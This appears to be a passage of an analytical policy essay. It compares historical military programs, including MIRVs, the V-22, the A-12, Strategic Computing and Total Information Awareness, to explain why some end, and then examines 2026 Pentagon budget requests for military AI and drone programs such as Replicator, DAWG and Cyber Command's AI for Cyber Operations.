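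Putting several independently targeted warheads on each missile (MIRVs) makes it more rewarding to strike first. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 missiles destroys only 500 silos and has no missiles left. If every missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and still have 333. Each side then has more reason to fear an attack and to launch quickly in a crisis. Bombers in the air and submarines at sea would survive, so a real attacker would still face retaliation.

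Many people saw the danger of MIRVs before the United States first deployed them in June 1970. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings in July and August 1969, when 113 House members supported resolutions for a moratorium. Senator Edward Brooke and 41 colleagues proposed negotiating a mutual ban on testing and deployment, according to a speech in the Congressional Record.

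In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, General Earle Wheeler advised Laird against a moratorium on tests. He thought the Soviet Union might test in ways the United States could not detect, and that the United States had little hope of learning how many Soviet missiles carried MIRVs. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon disagrees in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), pointing out that an official advisory committee told the Nixon administration it could monitor a ban on flight tests without on-site inspections.

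In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security advisor, said "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." Krepon argues that Kissinger and the other main participants did know what would follow. *Diverting the Arms Race* partly defends Kissinger on the grounds that he and Nixon misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. They could have known that the US advantage would be temporary and still been wrong about how long it would last.

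Organizational interest is a weak explanation for the US decision to build MIRVs. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine it in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason. Parts of the Air Force initially opposed MIRVs because they preferred bombers or single large warheads, and because MIRVs weakened the case for buying more missiles. Many Navy officers worried that a new submarine missile would take money from shipbuilding. Civilians in the defense secretary's office pushed the programs through, and won over the Air Force partly by agreeing to fund a large warhead it wanted.

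Green and Long think competition with the Soviet Union was the main reason US leaders sought more accurate missiles with more warheads. Officials worried that allies would lose confidence in the United States if it seemed to fall behind. Laird later wrote that MIRVs were the only practical response to the Soviet buildup because many members of Congress opposed higher defense spending. During the arms talks of the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year.

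But this explanation relies heavily on what officials said, and officials can give strategic reasons for things they want anyway. The Air Force did eventually become a strong supporter of accurate missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). One of the official reasons for MIRVs, getting past missile defenses, largely disappeared in 1972, when a treaty strictly limited those defenses, yet deployment continued.

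The other reason was to cover more targets, and the number of targets grew along with the arsenal. In the same volume, the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin report that the US target list rose from 10,000 sites in 1967 to about 16,000 in 1971, 25,000 by the mid-1970s and 40,000 in 1978. Planners added even minor targets once they expected to have the warheads for them. The long target list was therefore poor evidence that the country needed so many warheads, much as commanders' requests for free cyber operations are poor evidence that it needs a larger cyber force.

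The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in 1975. That year each side had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based intercontinental missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*. Over the next five years the US number stayed the same while the Soviet number more than doubled. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, up to ten each on the heaviest type, so MIRVs eventually put US silos in greater danger.

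The United States spent years looking for a safer way to base its next large missile, the MX. One plan would have moved 200 missiles among 4,500 shelters. The Air Force put the MX in ordinary silos in 1986, leaving the original problem unsolved.

Organizational interest is easier to see on the Soviet side. The government planned to choose between competing missiles from two design bureaus, but both bureaus had powerful patrons. The patrons' influence made it impossible to choose from the designs alone, so the government postponed the decision until after flight tests and then deployed both missiles. Military experts suggested saving money by not modernizing one of them, but the leadership ignored the suggestion.

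Whether MIRVs left the United States worse off on balance depends on what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had not built them. Arbatov and Dvorkin say the Soviet Union was responding to the US program. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that the Soviet Union kept building whether or not the United States did. The timing fits either view, because the Soviet government approved a heavy missile with MIRVs in 1969, after US flight tests had begun but before the United States deployed its own MIRVs.

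We can use the arms-race game described earlier to put a rough number on the disagreement. Each state got 3 if both held back and 2 if both built, and a state that held back alone got 1. If p is the chance that the Soviet Union would have matched US restraint, the expected payoff from holding back was 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. That is more than the 2 each state got when both built only if p is above 50 percent. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the failure to ban MIRVs a "truly fateful decision" that harmed US security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have got a ban past the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept it.

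### Two aircraft under one defense secretary

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. The Army started the program in the early 1980s but lost interest, and the Marine Corps became its main supporter. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed canceling it in April 1989, a month after taking office. He thought that it cost too much and that helicopters could do the job, though he didn't say that it couldn't work.

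The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Is Told to Stop Work on Plane Congress Wants* reported that Cheney's deputy ordered a halt to spending on production of the aircraft in December 1989. Congress kept funding it, and Cheney gave way in 1992, an election year. The Marines wanted the aircraft badly, and the two main contractors, Bell and Boeing, had factories in Texas and Pennsylvania, which had large delegations in Congress.

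Supporters of the V-22 also had a serious argument on the merits. In 1990 the Institute for Defense Analyses compared it with helicopters and found that it would do more for the same money, though the Pentagon's program analysts disagreed. A legislator who voted for the V-22 could therefore have been protecting jobs, trusting the institute's study, or both.

Two V-22 Osprey crashes in 2000 killed 23 marines. In January 2001 the Marine Corps removed the commander of its V-22 training squadron after a recording surfaced in which he urged marines to falsify maintenance records. *Cutbacks, Cancellation Possible for Osprey*, in the Los Angeles Times, described critical reports from Congress's audit office and the Pentagon's chief tester, and noted that Cheney, now vice president, again had doubts. The program survived after a review panel recommended fixing the aircraft instead of canceling it.

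The V-22 entered service in 2007 and flew in Iraq and Afghanistan. *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (Gertler 2011), a report for Congress, listed plans for 458 of them, most for the Marines. More than 60 people have died in V-22 accidents since testing began, including eight in a crash off Japan in November 2023. But the V-22 flies faster and farther than a helicopter and doesn't need a runway, so Congress's decision to keep funding it was not plainly a mistake. To show that it was, a critic would have to compare the V-22's cost and record with those of the helicopters the Marines would have bought instead.

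The A-12 was a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a development contract that capped the government's payments at about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the program was on track. Less than two months later, the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule, exceed the cap and be unable to absorb the loss.

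A Navy inquiry found that cost reports on the A-12 had shown serious trouble before Cheney spoke to Congress. Navy managers had given their superiors more hopeful estimates, which the inquiry blamed partly on pressure to present programs favorably. The Navy forced the vice admiral in charge of its aircraft programs to retire and removed the A-12's program manager. Hiding trouble could damage a career, but these officers had good reason to expect that admitting it would too.

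Cheney ended the A-12 on January 7, 1991, after the government had paid the contractors more than $2 billion. He said nobody could tell him how much it would cost to finish or when it would be ready. The Navy later bought a larger version of the F/A-18, a fighter it already had. Ending the program was also expensive, because the government and the contractors fought over it in court until 2014.

Cheney had started neither program, and the Soviet threat was fading for both, so neither fact explains why only the V-22 survived. Three differences probably mattered. The V-22 was public, its prototype had flown, and several members of Congress had made it a personal cause. The A-12 was highly secret and had never flown. Secrecy had hidden its problems, but it also meant that few legislators knew enough to defend it.

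The decision rules also differed. Congress wanted to keep the V-22 and could do so by voting money for it every year. The A-12 could not continue under its existing contract unless the Pentagon approved relief for the contractors, so Cheney could end the program by refusing that relief.

### Two computing programs

Strategic Computing was an early military AI program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over ten years. Japan had recently announced a national project to build intelligent computers, which helped DARPA persuade Congress that the United States needed one too.

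DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force a computerized assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. These promises were a sensible way to win allies, but they tied research to military products before anyone knew whether the research would succeed. The plan assumed that faster computers, better vision software and better reasoning software would all mature together.

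In 1985 the self-driving vehicle built under DARPA's Strategic Computing program followed a road for about a kilometer at walking pace, but shadows and changes in the road surface confused it. Software that reasoned from rules supplied by human experts worked on narrow problems and was hard to extend. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, concludes that the program never achieved the promised machine intelligence.

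DARPA's Strategic Computing program ended gradually. In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut AI funding sharply because he thought the field wasn't ready for large investments. Money moved toward faster computers, and by 1993 the program had faded into a broader federal effort on high-performance computing. Schwartz had made none of the original promises, so his decision fits the theory that newcomers find it easier to stop a program. It could also reflect honest disagreement about whether AI was ready, since many computer scientists shared his view. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no strong reason to fight for prototypes they couldn't use, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was also falling short.

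The program still had benefits, since it paid for parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and for research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University that later engineers built on. An evaluator in 1993 would have missed much of the value of the vehicle research. This is a good argument for patience with basic research, but a weaker one for promising the military a finished product by a certain date.

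Total Information Awareness began at DARPA in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Its researchers wanted to search large collections of travel, purchase and other records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. It was an intelligence program rather than an offensive one, but it is one of the few military AI programs that Congress has explicitly ended.

The main harm expected from Total Information Awareness was the loss of privacy, which critics raised while the system was still experimental. The program was more controversial because of its director, John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been convicted over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal of the 1980s, though a court later reversed the convictions. In February 2003 Congress restricted the program and demanded a report on it. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness that May. In July legislators learned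 that Poindexter's office was also planning a market where people could bet on events such as assassinations, and he resigned soon afterward.

Congress cut off the funding that September and closed the office. But the law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a secret annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main projects had moved, under new names, to a research organization at the NSA.

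Congress stopped the public program and closed the office that ran it, but intelligence agencies kept some of the work. They may have kept it because it was useful, or because they wanted the money and the mission. Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell which, and DARPA no longer had to defend the research in public.

### The five questions compared

The table puts the seven programs side by side. Some of the answers simplify a disputed history.

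| Program | When people learned of the costs | Who could stop it | Who gained from it | What rivals were doing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Before the 1969 decision | The president | A small part of the military | The Soviet Union had a secret program | Ended in 1969 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Some officials had doubts by the late 1960s | The Politburo, which deferred to the military | Smirnov's directorate and leading biologists | The United States had stopped | Expanded, then exposed in 1989–1992 |
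| US MIRVs | By 1969, before deployment | The president or Congress | Missile makers and, later, the Air Force | The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly | Deployed in 1970, matched from 1975 |
| V-22 | Price by 1989, safety problems by 2000 | Congress | The Marines, contractors and their home districts | The Soviet threat was fading | Entered service in 2007 |
| A-12 | In cost reports by early 1990, to Cheney later that year | The defense secretary | Navy aviators and two contractors | The Soviet threat was fading | Ended in 1991 |
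| Strategic Computing | During the mid-1980s | DARPA's managers | Researchers and computer makers | Japan's project was also falling short | Faded by 1993 |
| Total Information Awareness | In 2002, during research | Congress | A small DARPA office | Terrorist groups were the target | Closed in 2003, with parts moved |

Knowing the drawbacks early did not determine whether a program ended. Critics warned about both MIRVs and Total Information Awareness before deployment, but only Total Information Awareness lost its funding. The behavior of rivals doesn't explain well which programs ended either. The United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union still had them, and the Soviet Union expanded its program after the United States stopped.

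### What the ended programs have in common

Three conditions might explain why some programs ended: a decision maker with no stake in the program, weak allies, and a ready substitute.

| Program | Decision maker had no stake | Weak allies | Ready substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, nuclear weapons | Ended |
| A-12 | Yes | In Congress, but not in the Navy | Partly, existing aircraft | Ended |
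| Strategic Computing | Yes | Yes | Yes, other computing research | Faded |
| Total Information Awareness | Yes | Yes | Partly, work at other agencies | Closed, parts moved |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | No | Yes, nuclear weapons | Expanded |
| US MIRVs | Mostly | No | No cheap one | Continued |
| V-22 | Yes for Cheney, no for many legislators | No | Disputed, helicopters | Continued |

Having a leader with no stake in a program seems to help end it but is not enough. Nixon inherited both biological weapons and MIRVs but ended only the biological weapons program. Cheney inherited both the A-12 and the V-22 but ended only the A-12. His failure with the V-22 also shows that the person who wants to stop a program needs the authority to make the decision last.

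Having a substitute isn't enough to end a program either. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and some of its officials made the same argument that had persuaded Nixon, but its program continued. People may also disagree about whether something is a substitute, as Cheney and the Marines did about helicopters.

The explanation that best fits these histories is that programs ended when their allies were weak. The programs that ended had few defenders with both a strong interest in keeping them and the power to block cancellation, although the A-12 is a partial exception because the Navy wanted it. The programs that continued had strong support from the Marines and Congress, from civilian officials who feared falling behind the Soviet Union, or from Soviet scientists and generals.

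Organizational interest did not necessarily decide every case. A program may have weak allies because well-informed people can see that it has little value, which is probably part of the reason biological weapons lost support in Washington. Strong allies can reflect real value, and the V-22's supporters may have been right about the aircraft. The US MIRV program, however, had powerful allies whose main motive seems to have been rivalry.

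An offensive cyber program could resemble either the A-12 or the Soviet biological program. Because the A-12 was secret, it had few public defenders when its sponsor lost confidence in it. Secrecy protected the Soviet program from critics, since its sponsors still wanted it and controlled what their superiors heard. If this difference holds generally, a secret program's fate depends heavily on whether someone above it gets honest information from a source the program does not control.

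### The limits of chosen cases

These seven programs are not a fair sample. They are well known because their histories were dramatic or because someone wrote a good book about them. Four of the seven ended or faded, while historically a little under one in five major US weapons programs have been cancelled. Small programs that quietly continued or stopped left historians much less to study.

A feature shared by programs that ended can also be common among programs that survived. Say 60 of 100 programs have weak allies and 40 have strong ones. If 15 of the first group and 5 of the second end, three-quarters of the programs that end have weak allies. But 45 of the 60 programs with weak allies continue. Someone who studied only the programs that ended would greatly overestimate how vulnerable programs with weak allies are.

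With only seven cases, a pattern could also be a coincidence. If each case had a 50 percent chance of having some irrelevant feature, that feature would match all seven outcomes by luck once in 128 tries. A historian who considered 50 such features would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one perfect match. The judgments in the table are not precise enough to rule this out, and it is easy to judge a program's allies as weak after learning that they lost.

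Hindsight affects judgments of value as well. The legislators who saved the V-22 in 1989 did not know how it would turn out. In early 2001, after the two crashes and the falsified records, it looked like a case of Congress protecting a bad program. Ten years later the aircraft was flying combat missions, and the same votes could look farsighted. The 2023 crash made its safety a public issue again.

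## Budget records of current military AI programs

Hindsight is less of a problem with programs that are still running, because their budget requests show what officials wanted before anyone knew the outcome. Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to buy thousands of cheap drones, missed its target in August 2025. Eight months later, the Pentagon requested about 240 times as much for DAWG, the office that had absorbed Replicator. Congress has granted almost none of the increase so far, so the request is evidence of the Pentagon's preferences rather than of a government decision.

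### What Replicator promised and delivered

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023 as a way to counter China. It was supposed to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it in fiscal 2025, according to Task & Purpose.

The Washington Times concluded in a November 2025 review, cited by the drone news site DroneXL, that Replicator seemed to have fielded "only hundreds, not thousands" by the deadline. The exact number is secret. The Wall Street Journal reported a string of test failures in September 2025.

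Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article, gives several reasons for the shortfall. The drones had persistent technical faults, worked poorly with the military's command systems, and cost too much and took too long to build in large numbers. Some products that companies offered were unfinished or only concepts. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from other accounts, and Congress complained that it could not see the long-term costs.

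Most of these were failures of execution, which better management could fix. A harder problem was that Replicator never obtained software that could direct large swarms of different drones, and purchasing reform cannot guarantee that such software will work.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, to DAWG, under Special Operations Command. The theory of imitation for legitimacy predicts that institutions will rename and move programs after bad results, but a sensible manager might do the same if the old office had been the problem. Knowing whether the Pentagon also changed its methods would help distinguish between these explanations.

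Drone Dominance, a separate program that works closely with DAWG, held its first competition for small drones in early 2026. Its manager, Travis Metz, described the event at a Senate hearing in March, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). The program invited 25 companies to Fort Benning, where about 100 service members spent two weeks flying the companies' drones on simulated combat missions. They scored each drone's performance and said whether they would take it to war. The winners would share orders for 30,000 small attack drones, and three more rounds would follow with harder tests, larger orders and lower prices.

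Testing before buying makes it much harder to sell the Pentagon an unfinished product. But DAWG itself handles larger attack drones and uncrewed boats, and it keeps its results secret.

### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG has depended on one-time money from the start. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Department of War's list of research budget lines, lists $225.9 million for DAWG in fiscal 2026. Its totals add up only if all of that money came from the 2025 reconciliation law. DAWG's director, Steven Marks, told senators in March that the office was using "critical reconciliation funding" they had provided.

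The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation as follows.

| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defending sites against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Moving and supplying autonomous systems | $13.5 billion | 25% |
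| Software that lets the systems work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Staff, exercises and upkeep | $4.3 billion | 8% |

More than a quarter of the $54.6 billion would pay for defense, and only about a twelfth would pay for the kind of software that Replicator lacked. Calling the whole sum spending on offensive AI would therefore be misleading.

The 240-fold increase is also partly a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidated oversight of "all unmanned efforts." In March, Marks had told senators that DAWG focused on offense and that another task force handled defense against drones, but DAWG's budget line now includes money for both. The 2025 reconciliation law had set aside $2.5 billion for small drones. If that counts as earlier spending, the request is about 20 times the earlier total, which is still a very large increase for one year.

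Critics doubt that so small an office could spend the money well. DAWG would have up to five years to spend it. Over the full five years, that averages about $10.7 billion a year, or 47 times its 2026 funding. DroneXL predicted that DAWG would commit less than 60 percent of the money in the first year because it lacks the contracting staff. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lends this some support, noting that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. However, a five-year limit reduces the pressure to spend quickly that GAO has criticized in ordinary budgets.

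The same reconciliation request included another $48.9 billion for AI, of which $46 billion was for computing infrastructure. The public explanation for a $2.4 billion item called "AI-Enabled Deterrence" is that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities," and further details are classified. A legislator with only the public document could not tell whether that item was worth funding.

### What Congress has provided

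The table separates requests from money granted as of early December 2026.

| Budget line | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Granted for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG, base budget | None | $1 billion | Nothing final |
| DAWG, reconciliation | $225.9 million | $53.6 billion | Nothing |
| Cyber Command, "AI for Cyber Operations" | $5 million requested | $138 million | Nothing final |

House appropriators approved the full $1 billion in June, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The Senate's bill adds $3 billion for similar work, but neither bill has become law. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reports that no spending bill in Congress had included the reconciliation money by August.

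Little chance remains of getting the funding through reconciliation this year. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

Appropriators objected mainly to funding DAWG through reconciliation, not to its results, and they treated other programs the same way. The Senate committee also cut the request for Golden Dome, a planned national missile defense, and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" that program's success, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. House appropriators fully funded the DAWG money that the Pentagon requested through the regular budget process.

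Stopgap laws usually protect existing programs, but the Senate committee points out that they do not extend money from reconciliation. DAWG had no regular funding in 2026, so under a stopgap it presumably has only what remains of its $225.9 million. Golden Dome is in a similar position but has far more money. Its deputy director said in November that the stopgap was not slowing the work because the program still had 2026 reconciliation funds, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

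### The warning about momentum

In September 2026 Marks told a defense industry conference that he didn't know whether DAWG would get the full $53.6 billion. He was most worried about getting nothing, because then "the momentum that we have created" would fade. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* also quotes his reasons. He cited the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East and said an enemy could use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship.

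Pausing a program can be expensive, because engineers leave, suppliers close production lines, and someone has to pay to start again. An appeal to momentum is therefore not necessarily a sunk-cost argument. In an invented example, keeping a program alive for a year costs 10 and produces nothing useful that year, while restarting it after a pause would cost an extra 15. Keeping it alive is worthwhile if the chance of wanting it next year is above two in three. At 80 percent, the expected saving is 12, which exceeds the cost of 10, but at 50 percent it is only 7.5, so pausing is better.

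Marks said that all of DAWG's systems are classified, so nobody outside the Pentagon can do this calculation for it. He also said that an Army Special Forces group he had visited was training with six to eight different drone systems, each of which required different skills, and that he wanted the military to settle on one or two. Replicator had also struggled to make different systems work together. Buying large numbers of drones before choosing a standard could make this problem worse, though setting standards is part of DAWG's job and would take money.

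Marks has an obvious interest in his office's budget. He was a two-star general at the March hearing, and by September he was a three-star general and vice commander of Special Operations Command. His promotion fits a theory of career incentives but is very weak evidence for it, since the Army may have promoted him for other work. The evidence would be stronger if officers who recommended smaller drone programs had done worse in their careers.

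### A command for autonomous warfare

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in April 2026 that the Pentagon would create an organization for autonomous warfare inside an existing command. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense policy bill went further in June. It would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create a full combatant command under a four-star general, with its own powers to test weapons and buy some of them, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that by the end of September Hegseth was planning an "Autonomous Warfare Command," but the start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill.

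The idea came partly from countries at war. Congressional officials cited Ukraine, which created a separate drone force in 2024, and Russia, which did so in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Armies that fight with drones every day have strong reasons to organize them well, so this looks more like the copying for survival that Waltz described than copying for appearances.

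It is less clear whether a drone command would suit American needs. Combatant commands normally cover a region or a function, and a Senate committee staffer acknowledged that drones operate "in every domain." A new command could bring common training and standards, but it could also separate drones from the army, navy and air units that have to use them.

A permanent command would also create a lasting source of demand. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) told contractors that the command would provide "a durable organizational home" for requirements and "sustained demand." US Cyber Command started the same way, under Strategic Command, and became a top-level command after mixed results. Once a command exists, its staff will write requirements, and its commander will testify that the force is too small. They may be right, but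 they will be asking Congress for more of the drones their jobs depend on.

### AI for Cyber Operations

Cyber Command's AI request is far smaller, and its public justification is more detailed. "AI for Cyber Operations" is the command's first budget line for AI alone. Some of the pressure for it came from Congress, which had required a five-year AI plan in late 2022. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) describes four areas where the money is supposed to bring "measurable" improvement:

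- Intelligence work, by processing large datasets faster and tracking adversaries.
- Attack, by automating parts of planning and choosing targets, so that commanders have more options.
- Defense, by analyzing malicious software faster and standardizing reports.
- Shared foundations, such as training models, checking their reliability and giving staff access to language models on classified networks.

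Most of the planned improvements concern speed and volume. For attack, they include greater "operational throughput" and a shorter "targeting cycle time," but the published goals include no numbers. In the terms the command used in its reviews of the ISIS campaign, these are measures of performance, not effectiveness. The distinction could matter a great deal with AI. Suppose a force plans 50 operations a year and 10 achieve their purpose. AI then helps it plan 100, but still only 10 succeed because the force can get into only a few valuable networks. Throughput has doubled, but the country has at most saved some staff time.

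Those reviews recommended measurable criteria for effectiveness. For AI, this would mean recording how often operations planned with it achieved their aim, and comparing that rate with the rate for similar operations planned without it. Outsiders could learn something from the totals without seeing the targets.

The command expects to need $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. A staff that only wanted a larger budget would be unlikely to plan such a large fall. But these figures are not binding, and low future costs make a request easier to approve.

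The command has also had trouble organizing the work. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, quotes an official there who said that everyone was "doing their own 'home brew' thing." Several others wanted the new AI chief, Ronzelle Green, to consolidate these efforts. Green's predecessor held the job for about ten months and left before Congress granted any of the increase. The 2027 request would pay to copy the command's AI task force across the whole organization, which could help organize the scattered projects or add a new one in each part of the command.

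Cyber Command has good reasons to invest in AI. Budget documents cite China's spending on AI, and AI can now find software flaws quickly, which makes a slow force less useful in both attack and defense. These reasons support buying some AI but don't show that $138 million is the right amount.

### Where the demand comes from

Pressure to buy military AI also comes from the White House, companies, legislators and researchers. On June 5, 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed every part of the national security system to adopt AI faster. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) lists the memorandum's four themes as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

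An order to adopt AI gives officials a reason to buy it even if it helps little, because they would have to explain a decision not to follow the president's instructions. The themes of assurance and accountability could counteract this if someone checks whether the tools work. The memorandum cannot explain the requests for DAWG or Cyber Command, since the Pentagon sent the budget to Congress two months earlier. Its effect should be easier to see in the fiscal 2028 request.

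Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to several US military commands, and he discloses the company's commercial interest. He argues that the president's orders require AI software but provide no money for it. Commands mostly buy such software with money from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran has drained those accounts. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defense. None of it was specifically for AI software, so Lackey wants Congress to add a separate budget line for it.

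His account of the budget may well be right, and his declared interest doesn't make his argument false. But a separate budget line would remove a useful test. Making commanders choose between software and flying hours provides some evidence of what the software is worth. If the software had a protected budget, commanders would have reason to accept anything that might help, as they do with free cyber operations. The current test is imperfect, though, because a commander who is short of money during a war may cut a tool that would prove useful a year later.

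Contractors have competing interests. Lackey writes that newer defense technology companies receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. A large shift toward cheap drones could take business from the older companies that make expensive ships and aircraft and have more established allies in Congress. If contractors' influence alone decided budgets, the older companies would seem more likely to win.

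Legislators have local interests too. At the March hearing, Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire asked officials about helping ePropelled, a company in her state that she called the only US producer of drone motors. She also had a security argument, because the military is trying to stop using Chinese parts. She was one of the sharpest critics of the Pentagon's slow progress, so protecting a local contractor doesn't fully explain her questions.

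Research funding can create demand much earlier. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those for AI researchers. They describe a "one small problem" pattern, in which the Pentagon praises the progress of a military technology and then presents a remaining difficulty as the reason for more research. They also argue that calls for "basic research" often draw academics into military goals while making the connection easy to overlook.

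If every failure becomes the next research problem, no result can count against the whole effort. But ordinary science works in much the same way, and a call for research on better cancer drugs would also mention past progress and unsolved problems. The pattern would be more worrying if the same problem kept reappearing for many years without signs of progress. Grant calls show how officials present their goals, which may differ from what the researchers they fund do.

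The Pentagon drops some AI research budget lines. The Army had three with AI in their names in fiscal 2026, worth $68.2 million in total, and requested nothing for them in 2027. It may have ended the work or moved it elsewhere. A development line for the Pentagon's chief AI office fell from $330.3 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, while a line called Alpha-1 rose from $48.5 million to $645.9 million. Counting terminations or increases by name alone could therefore give the wrong answer.

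### Testing the rival explanations

There is good evidence that cheap drones matter in war. Senator Jack Reed told the March hearing that drones caused more than half of all battlefield casualties in Ukraine. A Pentagon adviser said that the United States had been paying $30,000 to $40,000 for a type of small drone that cost its adversaries about $500. In the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, US forces fired hundreds of attack drones, including a model based on an Iranian design, and Iranian drones contributed to American casualties. The government therefore had a military reason to buy more of these weapons, apart from any internal politics.

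The war in Ukraine explains the timing of the DAWG request better than the Iran war does. The budget came out only five weeks after the Iran war began, and the Pentagon normally settles most of its requests by December. Officials could have added money late, but President Trump and Hegseth had already ordered a large expansion of drone production in mid-2025. The Iran war better explains why officials kept pressing for the money. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that in October Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding as a one-time investment. This is probably the same money as the $53.6 billion, which was also a reconciliation request, although Oliverio treats the two as separate.

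But the Pentagon was not always eager to learn from Ukraine. Shaheen said that US military staff in Eastern Europe had told her that no Americans were in Ukraine studying its advances, and that "Ukraine" had become a bad word in the Pentagon. She also contrasted the Pentagon's six-month competitions with how Ukraine updates its drones every two weeks. Metz replied that his program had invited Ukrainian companies to compete, and two reached the first phase.

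Escalation of commitment explains this poorly. Biden administration officials started Replicator, and the officials who later requested $54.6 billion had no need to justify Hicks's promise. The theory predicts that newcomers will find it easier to stop, but these officials closed Replicator under that name and then expanded the work. They knew it had missed its target, but that doesn't show that the program did more harm than good, and it is reasonable to try again if you believe someone else managed the program badly.

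If execution was the problem, a cautious official would increase spending in steps as results came in. Drone Dominance roughly does this. The request for DAWG does not appear to, because it came before any published evidence that the office had solved Replicator's problems. In the same budget, the Pentagon asked for two-thirds less money for operational testing. Secret results might justify DAWG's increase, but Congress would need someone independent to check them.

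The way the Pentagon divided its money is the clearest support for the organizational-interest explanation. DAWG received less than a tenth of 1 percent of the base request, while nearly all of its funding depended on a reconciliation bill that might never pass. The military services therefore did not have to give up ships, aircraft or vehicles to pay for drones. Under Halperin's theory, which predicts this arrangement, organizations protect the work they see as central to their identity and accept new missions more readily when someone else pays. Hurst's explanation, that reconciliation suits one-time purchases of fast-changing technology, is also plausible, but it is less convincing for staff and upkeep, which cost money every year.

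The program's purpose has also widened. Replicator was meant for a possible war with China in the Pacific. By 2026 US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, was setting up its own autonomous warfare organization and expected DAWG's resources to help it fight drug traffickers. Officials who wanted to protect a program would look for new uses like this, but commanders in quieter regions may also have noticed that a cheap drone can do many jobs.

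Next year's base budget should provide a better test. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, indicated that the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if reconciliation failed. If the Pentagon makes those cuts over the services' objections, it will be strong evidence that its leaders believe what they say about the threat. If it again asks for extra money and leaves the older programs alone, organizational interest will look like a larger part of the explanation.

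## Evidence on measures meant to restrain these programs

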